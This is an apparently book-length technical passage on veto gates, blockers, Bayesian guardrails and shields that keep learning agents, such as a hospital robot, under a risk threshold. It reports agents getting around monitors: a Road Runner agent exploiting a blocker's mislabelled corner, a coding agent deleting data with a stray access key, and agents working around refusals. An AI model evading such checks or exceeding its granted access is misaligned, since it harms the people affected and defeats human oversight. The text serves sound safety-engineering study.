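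Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that this problem affects any rule that judges an act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without considering the alternatives. If such a rule gives a verdict on every act, permitting some risks and forbidding others, it will sometimes give different verdicts on morally equivalent acts, because enough permitted risks add up to a forbidden one. For example, a gate with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would block a single action with a 9.5% chance of a collision but allow 10,000 short cuts that together carry the same chance. Such rules also treat two forbidden acts alike even when one is clearly less bad, so a gate needs a way to pick the least dangerous action when all of them exceed the threshold.

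Lee-Stronach offers absolutists two solutions. The first ranks avoiding wrongdoing strictly above doing good, so any difference in the risk of wrongdoing, however slight, decides the choice. A robot that followed this rule would wait whenever waiting was at all safer. Under the second, when good results require doing wrong, their value can only approach a ceiling, which is set below the value of avoiding that wrong. The same kind of ceiling can be applied in the break-even formula. If the gate counts at most $B$ units of benefit, the threshold cannot exceed $B/(B+L)$, however much the agent expects to gain. A ceiling of 10 units would keep the patient threshold at or below about 1 in 10,000.

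Huemer's solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If wrongdoing that is certain has a large but finite weight $W$, a probability $p$ of wrongdoing has weight $pW$, and the puzzles disappear. The break-even rule is a version of this. Huemer also warns about budgets. Suppose a court system limits its chance of ever punishing an innocent person to 1%, and convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. A million convictions at that standard could still punish about ten innocent people, so a fixed total limit would forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society. To stay under the limit, courts would have to keep raising the standard of proof towards certainty.

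A hospital that ran the robot indefinitely on a single 1% budget would face the same problem. It could allow 0.5% in the first year, 0.25% in the second, and so on, but the robot would soon be doing very little. It is more sensible for people to set a budget for a stated period, weighing benefits against harms, and give the agent only the resulting number. They can then accept Huemer's trade-offs without letting the robot make new ones while it works.

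The gate shouldn't treat the risk of an action below the threshold as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. One difficulty is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting somebody on a ward is over the patient threshold, but divided among 100 patients it becomes 100 risks of 1 in 5 million, each far below the threshold. So the gate should add up the risks of an action before comparing them with the threshold, and subtract whatever risk it allows from the budget.

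### Extreme losses and regret bounds

Large losses also weaken the standard guarantees for learning algorithms. A typical guarantee sets a limit on regret that grows in proportion to $R$, the difference between the best and the worst reward possible in one step. For Exp3, a well-known algorithm that chooses repeatedly among $K$ actions and sees only the result of the one it took, average regret over $T$ steps against the best single action is at most about

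$$2.63\,R\sqrt{T K \ln K}$$

With two actions, 10,000 choices and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 310 units, a modest loss in exchange for learning. If a collision can mean a loss of 100,000 units, $R$ is 100,001 and the limit rises to about 31 million units. An algorithm could cause about 310 collisions and still meet it. Most runs may do far better than the limit, but it gives patients almost no protection. Average regret per choice is guaranteed to fall below 1 unit only after about 96 billion choices.

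Capping the loss lowers the limit without making anyone safer. If the algorithm counts a collision as a loss of 10 units, the limit falls to about 3,400, but the break-even threshold for collision risk becomes 1 in 11. A cap makes sense only if something else prevents collisions. With a gate in place, the learner can use ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, and the hospital can track collision risk separately through the risk budget. Regret then measures the robot's shortfall from the best policy the gate allows. It excludes deliveries lost to false vetoes because that policy loses them too.

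Plaut and colleagues include the risk of catastrophe in their guarantee. With their product score, regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the whole period without catastrophe minus the agent's. Regret cannot exceed 1, and even 0.01 is an extra percentage point of risk, so they require total regret, not just the average per step, to shrink towards zero as the period grows. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a hospital has to subtract the mentor's own risk from its risk budget. If a nurse steering the robot would have a 0.4% chance of a collision over the deployment, a 1% budget leaves 0.6% for the risk the learner adds.

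### What the designer must record

A threshold of 1 in a million means little without the assumptions behind it, including the loss assigned to a collision. If the hospital valued a collision at 1,000,000 units, the break-even threshold would be about 1 in a million, and the 1% budget would leave no margin below it. The record should give the loss in units, the events it covers, and the benefit used in the formula. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the hospital changed the threshold because it reassessed the harm or only because it wanted faster deliveries.

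The period needs a start, an end and a list of the machines it covers. If ten robots each have a risk budget of 1%, the chance of at least one collision is about 9.6%. If they share a single 1% budget, each choice is allowed a collision risk of 1 in 10 million. The record should also state whether the budget renews and who approves the renewal.

Who bears the risk matters as much as its size. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) says many philosophers accept that people have a right against being exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right against the harm itself. The hospital may accept risks to its own robot that it wouldn't accept for a patient. It also has to consider the risk to each patient. If the robot passes one bed 2,000 times at a risk of 1 in a million each time, that patient alone bears a fifth of the whole risk budget. With a separate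 limit of 1 in 10,000 per patient, the robot would have to take another route after 100 such passes.

Finally, the record has to name who may change the threshold. The agent must have no way to change it, including through forgotten access rights like those of the key that PocketOS's coding agent found. Staff whose performance depends on delivery times shouldn't be able to loosen the threshold on their own, though anyone should be able to tighten it. After a year without a collision, somebody will probably propose loosening it. A robot with a 1% risk of collision over the year has a 99% chance of avoiding one, and a robot with a 9.5% risk has about a 90% chance, so a year without a collision is very weak evidence that the hospital has the safer robot.

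## Estimating how dangerous an action is

A threshold of 1 in a million is useful only if the gate can determine whether a short cut's risk is above or below it. A year without a collision is too little evidence for that, and the hospital needs an estimate before the first accident.

It can train a program to imitate the vetoes of a human overseer, or set out several theories of how the corridors work and calculate the risk under each. (Researchers also calculate risk from a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, or treat distance from familiar situations as a warning sign.)

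### Imitating a human overseer

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used human vetoes to train blockers for three Atari games. A blocker is a classifier that sorts an agent's proposed actions into those to veto and those to allow.

In the first phase, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe one to the game instead and penalized the agent. The system stored each proposal with the screen image and a label for whether the researcher had blocked it. In the second phase, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict the labels. In the third, the blocker replaced the human, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stayed in place however well the agent played.

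A blocker also needs a replacement for each action it vetoes. In Pong, it replaced every vetoed action with moving the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the blocker never vetoed the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had at least one move.

The neural network gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker vetoes any proposal that scores above a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low cut-off, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. The early errors are then mostly false vetoes. But a cut-off high enough for the agent to learn may allow too much risk. A hospital that followed this rule alone would set the cut-off by how much freedom its robot needs, when it should set it by how bad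 a collision would be. It would do better to fix the highest acceptable risk first and abandon the task if the robot can't learn within it.

The score isn't a probability of catastrophe either. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers gave the catastrophic examples as much total weight in training as the safe ones, although safe ones are normally far more common. This helps a network learn from rare cases, but it inflates the scores. If 1 proposal in 166 is catastrophic, a score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real risk of about 1 in 166. The hospital would have to convert the scores before comparing them with its threshold, and checking the conversion at risks near 1 in a million would take millions of examples.

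### Results in three games

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with a blocker caused none and still learned to play both games well.

Road Runner was harder. The player runs from a coyote, and any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The blocker cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is a large improvement for a game. But at that rate an agent still dies 1,600 times in 16 million frames, which would be too often for a system used in a hospital ward.

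The Pong blocker kept working on agents of different designs. One had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker stopped it every time. But the danger in Pong is easy to see, since it depends only on where the paddle is and which way it is about to move.

Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that, after an initial period of human protection, received a penalty for each catastrophe but no longer had its actions vetoed. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe could never leave it better off. The agent still continued to cause them at a low rate.

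One possible reason was that the agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was that it forgot what it had learned. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, few appear in its recent experience, and further training can overwrite the earlier learning. To separate the two causes, the researchers turned each off in the Pong agent and counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode while the blocker protected it.

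| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone did not help, but switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters, so forgetting seems to have caused most of them. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A blocker whose training has ended doesn't forget, so there is good reason to keep it running after the agent seems to have learned to avoid that action.

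### The corner at the top of the screen

An earlier blocker for Road Runner failed. In this game, dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than in the second, and learning agents are known to exploit this. The blocker stopped the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, they became almost as frequent as for an agent with no oversight.

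Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. The picture looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the blocker let the agent's actions through. The agent had tried many actions at random, with no plan to deceive the blocker, and repeated the few that got past it because they earned points.

The researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A 95% reduction for so little work is encouraging, but it is worrying that a few wrong labels could have such a large effect and that nobody noticed them until the agent had exploited the resulting errors.

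### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time $C$ with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about four hours and 25 minutes.

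The total was that low because the untrained agent constantly proposed catastrophic actions. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. Training a blocker therefore takes more human labour when the agent is already safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might play 100 million frames before seeing every room with a dangerous ledge, they estimated a year or more of labour.

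If a hospital robot's blocker needed 120 dangerous examples and one proposal in 166 was dangerous, a nurse would have to judge 19,920 proposals, nearly twice as many as the robot makes in its whole deployment. And 120 examples were enough only for a danger as simple as the one in Pong.

Vetoes can make the examples less varied. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples around those two would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games in the middle or on the right. A hospital could likewise start its robot at different points in the building, if somebody is ready to stop it.

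Saunders and colleagues proposed other ways to save labour, such as using a simulation to find catastrophes early, collecting explanations along with the labels, and calling the overseer only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The last needs a program that always calls the overseer when the danger is new, which is nearly as hard to build as the blocker.

### Blockers since 2025

Robotics researchers have mostly used human interventions to teach the robot itself. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this work through systems in which a supervisor decides when to take over, systems that request help when a situation looks new or risky, and systems that store the supervisor's corrections as training data. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model to decide when to intervene, which raised success and reduced the number of human interventions on several real manipulation tasks. But the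 main problem in that work was slow, unproductive exploration, so the model detects attempts that are making no progress and wouldn't necessarily recognise a catastrophe.

Classifiers still do worse in use than in testing. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that a classifier that judges whether a robot has succeeded can reach 95% precision before the robot starts learning and still make many mistakes afterward. The researchers retrain it whenever someone corrects a label. This is sensible when a mistake produces only one bad training signal, but a blocker that learned from its misses would have to let a catastrophe happen to get each correction.

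For software agents, training on recordings partly avoids this problem. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor by replaying recorded runs one action at a time. A replay ends when the monitor intervenes or when the harm from an unsafe action can no longer be prevented. The monitor gets no credit for prevention once the harm has occurred. A designer can lower $\rho$ by selecting recordings in which catastrophes are common, and replaying them causes no new harm. The method also rewards early warnings, which the Atari blockers didn't need because every catastrophe in those experiments could be avoided at the last moment.

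Some gates need no training on vetoes. *OSGuard* (2026) gives a language model written instructions, the task, the current screen and the proposed action, and the model classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. This makes a gate much easier to set up, but its accuracy depends on what the language model has already learned about danger.

Learned guards have had uneven results. *StepGuard* (2026) tested one on agents that attackers were trying to hijack. On the benchmark AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent's score for useful work rose slightly, from 89.7 to 90.7. On AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the score for useful work also fell, from 73.3 to 66.7. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, not much less than the 0.8 seconds a person needed for a frame of Pong. Another guard, TS-Guard, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to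 6.2% but correctly judged only 56 of 100 independent, human-checked recordings.

*AgentGuard* (2026) learned 15 rules from coding agents' abnormal behaviour and compared 300 runs with and without them. The rules made 129 runs safer, and 100 of those still completed all the harmless work. Some harmless work went undone in 55 runs, so 26 runs lost work without becoming safer.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to be cautious about such scores. Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so a blocker's error rates on proposals from an agent with no gate may not predict how well the blocker will work once the gate is running. The Space Invaders agent that kept to the left is a simple example.

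A guard can also measure danger without using probabilities. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines the safety of a state as the best margin the agent can still guarantee:

$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is positive while the agent is clear of failure and negative once it has failed. The formula finds the lowest margin under each policy and takes the highest of these. If the hospital robot is two metres from the stairs on a wet floor and needs two and a half metres to stop, the value is −0.5 metres. The formula therefore works very well for harms that become unavoidable many steps before they happen. But a margin in metres doesn't measure how likely the floor is to be wet, so the hospital can't compare it with a risk budget.

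### A committee of theories

A blocker copies an overseer's decisions without any explanation of why an action is dangerous. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from such explanations. Their method uses Bayesian statistics to weight competing theories by how well they predict the data.

The theories are like a committee of wise people. Each member's theory fits the available data, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it never understates the risk, but one alarmist can block any action. The solution is to take account of how plausible each theory is.

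Let $\tau$ be a theory and $D$ the observations so far. The weight of the theory, called its posterior probability, is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

where $P(\tau)$ is its plausibility before any data and $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability it gave to each observation $z$. Suppose the hospital has three theories about an unfamiliar corridor:

| Theory | Weight | Risk of a collision |
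|---|---|---|
| Patients almost never use the corridor | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Patients sometimes step out of a side room | 4.9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| A hidden door opens onto the corridor | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The *averaged estimate* multiplies each risk by its weight and adds the results:

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid a,\tau)$$

Here $P(H=1 \mid a,\tau)$ is the probability that action $a$ causes harm if theory $\tau$ is true. The total is 4.4 in a million, or about 1 in 227,000. A gate with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would allow the shortcut.

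The *most cautious plausible theory* is the one with the greatest product of weight and risk. The three products are 0.95, 2.45 and 1 per million, so the gate selects the theory about the side room. It then uses that theory's unweighted risk, 1 in 20,000, and blocks the short cut. The hidden door would be more dangerous, but the hospital has too little reason to believe in it for that theory to be selected.

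Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data this estimate is never lower than the true risk, provided that each observation is an independent draw from the same source. By then the true theory has the greatest weight, so another theory can have the largest product only if its risk is higher than the true theory's. The proof does not show how many observations are enough, and a robot could have an accident before collecting that many.

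### A bound for shifting data

A learning agent's observations are not independent draws from one source. As the robot learns, it changes its routes, which changes the situations it observes. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a shortlist of theories. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the length of the shortlist.

The gate ranks the theories from most to least plausible, with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and keeps the $n$th theory if

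$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + \dots + w_n)$$

It then uses the highest risk on the shortlist. For the unfamiliar corridor, the result depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| Value of α | Theories on the shortlist | Estimated risk | Verdict at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rare patients only | 1 in 1,000,000 | Allow |
| 0.01 | Rare patients, side room | 1 in 20,000 | Block |
| 0.001 | All three | 1 in 1,000 | Block |

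The designer chooses $\delta$, an acceptable chance that the whole method fails, and sets $\alpha$ below $\delta$ times the true theory's initial weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is at least the true risk for every action at every step.

The reason is that the true theory rarely loses most of its weight by bad luck. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average. They compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a share had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting price, buying it and waiting to sell at that point would be profitable on average. In the same way, the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting weight. As long as it stays above that level, it remains on the shortlist, so the highest risk estimate on the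 shortlist is at least as high as the true theory's.

The guarantee makes the robot very cautious. With 1,000 theories that are equally plausible at the start and a $\delta$ of 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below 1 in 100,000, so even a theory that the data have made extremely unlikely can block an action. The hospital must also count $\delta$ against its risk budget, because nothing limits the risk when the method fails. If the budget is 1% and the hospital allots a tenth of it to $\delta$, $\alpha$ has to be below 1 in a million, and the robot may only take short cuts that are safe under almost every theory the hospital can think of.

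### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these estimates in their ten-option game with explosions, a kind of bandit. Bandits are standard test problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Every arm had ten features, each present or absent. Some features added 1 to the arm's average reward, and the agent had to learn which ones did from noisy rewards. There were $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible theories about which features added reward, all equally plausible at the start.

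The researchers set the explosion limit at about the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. They meant this to resemble a business in which profit conflicts with safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps and also ended early if the gate rejected every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared several thresholds.

A gate given the true theory for comparison allowed almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. Even with correct estimates, 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion about 93% of the time. The gate that used the averaged estimate prevented all deaths at low thresholds and allowed frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the gate given the true theory.

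With $\alpha$ close to 0, the gate blocked almost everything, because the shortlist held hundreds of theories and a given arm was nearly always likely to explode under at least one of them. Deaths and rewards were both rare, even at the more permissive thresholds.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the gate rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, the shortlist contains only the most plausible theory, which early in an episode is little better than a guess. Before the first choice, all 1,024 theories have the same weight, so the rule keeps about $1/\alpha$ theories. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the gate would use ten arbitrarily picked theories and leave out the other 1,014.

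Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave results similar to the averaged estimate, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The rule based on the most cautious plausible theory was about as strict as a small $\alpha$, although it assumes independent data and the bandit's data were not independent. In this experiment, the simple average did roughly as well as the shortlist at its best settings, with much less calculation. The shortlist has a guarantee that the average lacks, but the guarantee holds only at settings where the agent can do very little.

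A further test measured how often the shortlist overestimated the true risk when an agent chose arms at random and nothing blocked it. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is vacuous once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger $\alpha$, the actual frequency was much higher than this bound. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. Most of the overestimates were for arms that weren't very dangerous, so the overall frequency alone made the estimator look safer than it was.

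### From 1,024 theories to a building

A computer can update 1,024 theories exactly. With thirty features instead of ten, there would be more than a billion, and nobody can list every theory of how a hospital works. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights. They add that the shortlist is much harder to approximate than the weights, and that the gate would also have to search for a suitably cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. Approximation also weakens the guarantee, which covers only the exact calculation.

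Bengio has continued this work under the name Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The most detailed successor is the 2026 paper on an honest predictor by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. They train a network to approximate the posterior and have a separate program apply the veto. They label each statement in the training data as either an observation or someone's claim, so that the network learns to estimate what is true rather than what people would say.

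The paper's gate measures how much an output raises the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm, and withholds the output if the increase is too large. At low probabilities, this limits the factor by which an output may multiply the risk. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds about 2.3, and so does a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, although the second adds a thousand times as much probability. A hospital with a risk budget would have to convert these figures back into probabilities before adding them up. The paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment and acknowledges that many outputs, each acceptable on its own, could together exceed it.

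Under the central theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error, and the factor by which training can increase that share. The argument that both numbers are small seems reasonable if training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, but neither number can be calculated in practice. Testing could refute the claim that both are small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove it.

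The paper reports no experiment and leaves testing to future work. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, says it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other systems. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail. For now, the ten-armed exploding bandit seems to be the main published evidence of how these estimates behave.

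### Situations the estimator has not met

The Road Runner blocker failed on a picture unlike its training data. A classifier may give a confident low danger score to an unfamiliar situation. Bayesian estimates handle such situations better in principle, because theories that match on past data can make different predictions about a new case, and that difference raises the cautious estimate of danger.

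This advantage depends on having the right theory among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two false theories, one in which heads is more likely and one in which tails is. As the tosses continue, the weight keeps shifting between the two theories without ever settling, and at times nearly all of it is on one of them. Similarly, if none of the hospital's theories includes a hidden door, the robot will get no warning of one, however cautious the choice among those theories.

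*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also notes that the probability of harm is undefined in a situation that has practically zero probability under the system's theories. It suggests rejecting any query about a situation that is too improbable, especially where harm could follow. This is a reasonable default for a gate, but it guarantees false vetoes in new places, where the robot has most to learn.

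Bengio, Richardson and colleagues likewise claim only that more training should make overconfident answers rare among the queries the system normally receives. Some may remain, and rare queries could include the dangerous ones.

### A learner that finds the errors

The risk from an estimator's errors depends on how often the agent takes the misjudged actions, as well as on how many there are. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 possible shortcuts, and the gate wrongly passes one with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 per use. A robot that chose among them at random 10,000 times would take that shortcut about ten times, with a total risk of about 0.1%. If the shortcut is the fastest, a robot that learns will come to use it every time, and the risk over 10,000 trips rises to about 63%, although the gate's error rate is still one in 1,000.

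In Road Runner, an agent found loopholes in a classifier. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem for Bayesian gates too, since an agent could do the same to a neural network that estimates the risk.

The 2026 theorem doesn't close this gap. It concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors by the predictor, such as a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. Purely as an illustration, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues calculate that if each error in the dangerous direction had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The Road Runner agent needed only one kind of error, in a corner of the screen, and could return there repeatedly. The theorem doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or queries designed to mislead the predictor. A learning agent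 can benefit from such mistakes even if nobody designed the query.

Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the overseer back for more rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. In the hospital, a nurse would judge the short cuts the robot takes now, especially any it has recently started to favour. A nurse who looked only at routes from the first month would miss the ways the robot has since learned to get around the veto.

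## Placing the veto between choice and action

Suppose the gate estimates that a short cut carries a collision risk of 1 in 20,000, five times the hospital's threshold. It vetoes the short cut, but the robot is still at the junction and has to do something. The designer has to decide what happens after a veto, and make sure the gate decides before the action has any effect.

### From proposal to commitment

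*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate for language models that act through software tools. Each decision has four stages. First, the agent proposes an action. Second, a trigger selects the proposals that need checking, which in JevAct are calls that change something, such as a booking, and messages that end the agent's attempt. Third, a check passes or flags the selected proposal. Fourth, the system commits the action or returns it to the agent for revision. A similar trigger for the hospital robot would let it turn its camera without a check, but not start its motors.

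A gate can veto only the actions it examines, so what triggers the check matters as much as the check itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that nothing a language model writes can make a forbidden action run if the gate applies its rules correctly and every action must pass through it. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's data using an access key from an unrelated file. A gate that covered only the tools the company meant the agent to use could have missed the deletion command.

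### What the gate does with an unsafe action

A gate can act before or after the agent chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls these arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding. Under pre-shielding, also known as masking, the agent chooses from a list of safe actions. Under post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the gate replaces an unsafe choice. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also describes projection, in which the gate substitutes the safe action most similar to the one proposed. The gate can also end the attempt or have the agent choose again.

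| Response | What the gate needs | Effect on the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe actions beforehand | The risk of every available action, normally from a model | The agent takes its favourite among the safe actions |
| Replace the choice | The risk of the proposal, and a known safe action | None until a veto, then possibly a large change |
| Substitute the nearest safe action | A model, and a measure of how similar actions are | The smallest change to each vetoed action |
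| Ask for another choice | The risk of each proposal, and a final fallback action | Depends on how the agent responds to a refusal |
| Stop or reset | The risk of the proposal, and a safe place to stop | The task ends unfinished |

Replacing, asking again and stopping can all work without a model of the environment. The human-trained blockers for Atari games, for example, evaluated one proposed action at a time. But these methods can't guarantee safety without a model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do that affects safety, however the gate changes the action.

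Projection suits actions that are numbers. If the robot proposes 1 metre per second and the highest safe speed is 0.6, it drives at 0.6. But this speed is at the limit of the model's safe range, so a small error in the model can make it dangerous. Projection makes little sense for a choice between corridors, which have no obvious order. To change the robot's plans as little as possible in that case, the gate can substitute the safe route that the robot rates highest. Pranger and Könighofer list this option alongside simpler ones, such as braking or always taking the safest action.

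The choice of response also affects exploration. Suppose the robot explores by picking at random among five options: waiting and four routes, two of which are too dangerous. With masking, it waits a third of the time and tries each safe route a third of the time. If the gate instead replaces every dangerous choice with waiting, the robot waits three fifths of the time and tries each safe route a fifth of the time. The two gates are equally safe, but the second gives the robot 40% less experience of the safe routes.

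Replacement can perform better than masking, however. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Replacement also works with any learning algorithm, while masking needs one that can choose from a changing list of actions.

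Asking again until a proposal passes gives the same result as masking if the robot picks at random each time. An agent that always proposes its top-ranked action would repeat it forever, so it needs to learn why the action was blocked. JevAct sends the language model a short explanation. On a set of customer-support tasks for a telecoms company, this improved the performance of all eight models tested. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the main failure on those tasks was giving up too early, so the result is stronger evidence of improved reliability than of preventing harm.

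JevAct also limits the number of revisions. After two refusals of a call that changes something, it commits the next proposal without checking it. The robot picking at random would then still take a dangerous route 6.4% of the time ($0.4^3$). This rule prevents an endless cycle of refusals and revisions, but it means JevAct is not a full veto, which would have to end in a fallback action. An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. *Agentao* (2026) describes another system for running agents, in which the gate returns an instruction with each refused call not to attempt the same thing by other means.

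The simplest response to a veto is to stop. The gate in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run when it blocks a proposal, and treats an error or a late answer from the checker as a block. This suits an agent working on files, because the files will still be there later, but a robot that stops in the doorway of an operating theatre may create a new danger. Resetting to the starting point is easy in a simulation, but in a hospital somebody has to move the robot back, and that journey needs a gate too.

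### The shield

A shield is a gate computed from a model of the environment, which lists the actions the agent may take in each state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. The shield calculates risk over the next $h$ steps, called the lookahead horizon. Let $P_h(s)$ be the chance of staying safe for $h$ steps from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as it can. The chance of staying safe after taking action $a$ is then

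$$P_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P_{h-1}(s')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. With a threshold of $\theta$, the shield allows every action for which

$$P_h(s,a) \ge 1-\theta$$

Suppose the robot is heading for the stairwell. If it drives on, there is a 99% chance that the next stretch of floor is dry, in which case it can certainly stop in time. There is a 1% chance that the floor is wet, and then even the best reaction ends in a fall half the time. A shield that considers only the next step finds no danger, because the robot cannot reach the stairs that soon. With a longer horizon, the chance of staying safe is

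$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$$

The risk of 1 in 200 is far above the robot's threshold of 1 in 5,001, so the shield blocks the action while there is still time to stop.

The calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the robot can take any action the shield allows and may take a new risk at every step. Brorholt and colleagues' shield has no memory, so it does not account for risks the robot has already taken. The hospital therefore has to track its risk budget separately.

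Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on small grids. In one, an agent had to cross slippery squares beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding sideways. With a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it learned the task early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The software has to store every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments, and building a faithful model is still the hardest part. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the model's probabilities while the agent learns, so the designer doesn't need them in advance but still has to know which states can follow which.

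### When no action passes

A shield that allows some risk will sometimes let the agent reach a state where every action is above the threshold. An empty list is no help to a robot that is already sliding. In such a state, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows every action whose chance of staying safe is within a margin $\kappa$ of the best:

$$P_h(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} P_h(s,a') - \kappa$$

Suppose braking has a 4% risk, steering into the wall 4.5%, and continuing 30%. With $\kappa$ at one percentage point, the robot may brake or steer into the wall. Pranger and Könighofer set $\kappa$ to zero, which would require the robot to brake.

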